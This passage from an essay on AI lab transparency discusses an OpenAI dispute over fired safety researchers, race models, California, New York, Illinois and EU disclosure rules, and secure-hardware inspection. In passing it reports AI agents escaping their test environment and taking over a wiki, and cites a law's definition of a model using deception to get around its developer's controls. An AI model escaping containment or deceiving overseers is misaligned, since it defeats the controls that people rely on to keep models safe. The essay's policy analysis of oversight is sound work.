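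The three then published a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups. They feared that the company's statements about their dismissal had made colleagues less willing to disagree openly about safety. They also urged OpenAI to keep its promise to let in outside safety monitors. Korbak said that talking to METR was his job, and that OpenAI had told him the problem was how he did it but gave no details. According to the letter, Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems easy to monitor, and had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. He believes OpenAI fired the three for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests.

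OpenAI rejects this. It says an investigation found that the dismissed employees had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information, which it calls a breach of trust. It says the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI answered the letter with an internal memo and a public statement.

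Outsiders can't settle the dispute without knowing what the researchers shared. Nolan cites a Bloomberg report that some of the information concerned the architecture of OpenAI's infrastructure. An investigator might well need that kind of information to understand how the agents escaped, but it could also help a hacker break in or show a competitor how OpenAI runs its experiments. If the report is right, both sides could be describing the same material accurately.

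### How much outsiders are missing

Redwood Research's Buck doubts that labs have many secrets that matter for safety. He thinks outsiders mainly lack good information about how labs train their models to behave, what problems come up, and how the labs fix them. For example, labs have published very little about character training, which shapes a model's personality and values. He thinks secrets about a model's architecture rarely matter for safety. Some employees he knows moderately changed their minds about the risks after seeing inside information, but others say it made little difference.

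This is a good reason not to assume that labs are hiding something terrible. But Buck talks to lab employees all the time, and his estimate that inside access gives about 2.5 months of foresight applies to people with similar connections. A regulator or journalist without such contacts is further behind. Buck also expects the gap to grow if AI starts to speed up research dramatically, which is when outsiders would most need the information.

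Labs may also have commercial reasons to publish. Safety papers help them to recruit researchers, and businesses that buy AI want evidence that it is reliable. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* shows that the four companies selling mainly to other businesses got about five times as many points as the rest for disclosing how they build their models. (They may also have had less to lose, since none of the four had the best model.)

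Customers mostly reward a lab for preventing harm to themselves. If a lab's research makes a global catastrophe less likely, its competitors' customers benefit just as much as its own, so nobody has much reason to pay extra for it. The market therefore gives a lab more reason to publish work on preventing leaks of customer data than work on preventing models from escaping human control.

Some disclosures would do harm. A full description of how a classifier recognizes dangerous requests would help people write requests that it misses, and criminals can use high hacking scores to choose which model to try. A lab can reduce these risks by publishing how often a safeguard fails without explaining how to make it fail.

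### Disclosure during a race

Publishing test scores could also make labs take more risks. *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) studies this with a model of teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses how much care to take, s, from 0 to 1. Care slows a team down, so the team with the highest c − s wins, and its AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

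A team's payoff is 1 if it wins without a disaster, 0 if there is a disaster and 1 − e if another team wins without one. The enmity, e, therefore measures how much each team minds losing. With two teams, the amount of care they take depends on what they know (s can't exceed 1):

- If neither team knows any capabilities, both choose s = µ/(2e).
- If each team knows only its own, it chooses s = c/(1 + e).
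- If both teams know both capabilities, the leader chooses s = Δ/e, where Δ is its lead.

The last formula depends on what the weaker team could gain by overtaking. The weaker team can win only by taking less care than s − Δ, so winning is worth at most s − Δ to it. Letting the leader win is worth (1 − e)s. It therefore has no reason to overtake as long as the leader's s is no more than Δ/e.

| What the teams know | Chance of disaster if µ = 2 and e = 1 | Chance of disaster if µ = 1 and e = 0.5 |
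|---|---|---|
| No capabilities | 0% | 0% |
| Only their own | 33% | 56% |
| Both capabilities | 42% | 42% |

Armstrong and colleagues concluded that the danger grows as teams learn more about their own and each other's capabilities. That is true when µ = 2 and e = 1, but when µ = 1 and e = 0.5, the teams are safer knowing both capabilities than knowing only their own. Real labs already know roughly how good their own systems are, so we can't tell from the model whether publishing scores would make a race between them more or less dangerous.

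The model also covers only one kind of disclosure. An incident report needn't reveal how capable a lab's best model is, and a published safeguard could let other labs take the same care without slowing down as much. But Trager and colleagues argued in *Welfare Implications of Safety-Performance Tradeoffs in AI Safety Research* (2022) that developers may respond to better safety techniques by building more powerful systems, which could cancel out the benefit. If a technique halved the chance of an accident each time someone used an AI agent, but companies then used agents three times as often, there would be 50% more accidents.

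### What the law requires

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, was the first American state law to require frontier AI developers to publish safety information. Its main requirements apply to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train very large models. They must publish a framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risks, meaning risks of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion of damage in a single incident. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish a summary of their assessment of these risks and say how much outside evaluators were involved.

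They must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is imminent danger of death or serious injury. They must also send the state's emergency office a summary, normally every three months, of any assessment of catastrophic risks from models they use internally.

A company can redact its published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must describe what kind of information it has removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted version for five years. It does not need advance approval for the redactions. California also exempts the reports on incidents and internal use from its public records law, so the public learns least about the models that only a lab's staff can use.

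The law defines a critical safety incident narrowly. Loss of control over a model counts if it causes death or injury. Deception counts if the model uses it to get around the developer's controls outside a test, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The takeover of a wiki might well not qualify.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, closely follows California's law. It also allows redactions for trade secrets, but gives companies only 72 hours to report an incident. Illinois's SB 315 takes effect at the same time and, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster, is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. Unlike a reader of a redacted document, an auditor could check whether a lab's published account matches its records.

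In the European Union, AI companies can sign a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories give the EU's AI Office their safety frameworks and a report on each of their most advanced models, generally without redactions. They publish summaries only where needed to assess or reduce the risks, and can leave out sensitive commercial information. They must report serious incidents within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm.

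The EU's rules apply mainly to models that companies put on the market. The AI Act's preamble suggests that the rules don't cover a model used only for internal processes that aren't essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights. A lab could argue that a research assistant for its own staff is therefore exempt, though the argument would be weaker if the assistant was essential to building the models it sold.

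Article 78 of the AI Act requires authorities to request only the information they strictly need and to keep it confidential. This could make labs more willing to share information with regulators, but a lab could also use it to dispute every request. Tran criticizes the provision for leaving "strictly necessary" undefined and for letting companies claim trade secrets with little evidence.

These laws mostly cover risk assessments and incidents. None requires a lab to publish its training methods or its models' raw reasoning, the two disclosures that would help competitors most.

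### Telling a regulator or an evaluator

A lab that is worried only about competitors can safely give a regulator its full test results, training methods and examples of raw reasoning, as long as the regulator doesn't leak them. But *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) lists leaks of sensitive commercial information among the dangers of closer government oversight.

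Confidentiality is less reassuring to a lab that fears punishment, since the regulator receiving its report may be the one to punish it. The United States reduces this problem in aviation by having NASA, which doesn't regulate airlines, collect confidential reports of safety problems. Pilots who promptly report an unintentional violation can usually avoid a penalty from the regulator. A similar system for AI could bring in more reports of near misses. It would be a bad way to handle incidents that harm people, because victims need to know what happened and may be entitled to compensation.

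Labs can also give private evaluators access. OpenAI gave METR and Redwood Research six days of access after the Hugging Face attack, and METR published a detailed report in late August. Critics said this was too little time and access for a proper investigation. In September, Anthropic said it would let outside evaluators such as METR verify its safety practices. But evaluators who depend on a lab's invitation have a reason not to upset the lab, and a lab with something serious to hide can choose not to invite them.

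### Publishing later

Delayed publication suits training methods because competitors soon catch up anyway. Before publishing a reliability technique, a lab could share it confidentially with other labs, at some commercial cost.

Delay is much worse after an incident, because the people affected may need to change passwords or repair their systems. A researcher who finds a security flaw in software typically tells its maker at once and publishes the details later, often after 90 days. A lab could likewise warn victims immediately, tell a regulator within days and publish a full account once it had fixed the weakness. OpenAI could have warned the wiki's owners without revealing anything about how it trains its models.

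### Protecting employees who speak up

Employees often know about an incident before anyone outside does, so protecting them makes discovery more likely. SB 53 protects staff who work on critical safety risks if they report a serious danger to California's attorney general, to federal authorities or to people inside the company who can act on it. Large labs must also provide an internal channel for anonymous reports.

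This probably doesn't protect someone who shares information with a group such as METR. Charlie Bullock of LawAI wrote in a post quoted by Nolan that he knew of no law covering such disclosures, and that there probably shouldn't be one. If the law protected disclosures to any private group, an employee could leave with valuable secrets and claim to be worried about safety. Bullock reserved judgement on whether OpenAI had been right to fire the researchers.

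A narrower rule could protect employees who talk to regulator-approved evaluators that must keep trade secrets confidential. It would help most in cases like Korbak's, where a company asks an employee to work with an evaluator, and the company and employee later disagree about what the employee was allowed to say.

### Secure hardware

Technology might let a lab prove something about a model without trusting anyone to keep a secret. *NDAI* (Stephenson, Miller and colleagues, 2025) proposes a system for inventors who fear that an investor will steal their idea. The inventor and the investor each send an AI agent into a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a computer whose contents even the computer's owner shouldn't be able to read. The inventor's agent reveals the idea and the two agents negotiate. If they agree, the system releases the idea to the investor and the payment to the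 inventor; otherwise, it deletes everything.

A regulator could use similar hardware to inspect a lab. The regulator's program would examine the weights, training records or raw reasoning inside the sealed environment and release only the result. In one respect this is easier than selling an invention, because the regulator, unlike a buyer, never needs to obtain the secret.

The hardware might not be secure enough for a very valuable secret, so Stephenson and colleagues suggest splitting the key to it among several providers. Suppose that k of them would have to collude to steal the secret, each breach has a probability p of being detected, and each provider pays a penalty C if the theft comes to light. Stealing doesn't pay if the secret's value is at most

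k · C · (1 − (1 − p)^k) / (1 − p)^k

With a 50% chance of detection and a penalty of $10 million, the arrangement protects these values:

| Providers that would have to collude | Most valuable secret it can protect |
|---|---|
| 1 | $10 million |
| 3 | $210 million |
| 5 | $1.55 billion |
| 8 | $20.4 billion |

A frontier model's weights could be worth tens of billions of dollars, so a lab would want at least eight providers, or much larger penalties. Stephenson and colleagues suggest that an inventor reveal only part of a secret worth more than the limit. A lab could similarly put its raw reasoning in the sealed environment and keep the weights out.

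The formula assumes that the chances of detection are independent. If all eight providers used chips with the same hidden flaw, one attacker might be able to break into all of them without anyone noticing.

The regulator would also need to know that the lab had submitted the model it actually uses. Cryptographic proofs of which model gave an answer, like those in Anthropic's FlashProve prototype, might help. Even then, an inspection program mainly finds the problems its designers thought to look for, so an investigator would still have needed to ask OpenAI's staff how its agents got out of their test environment.
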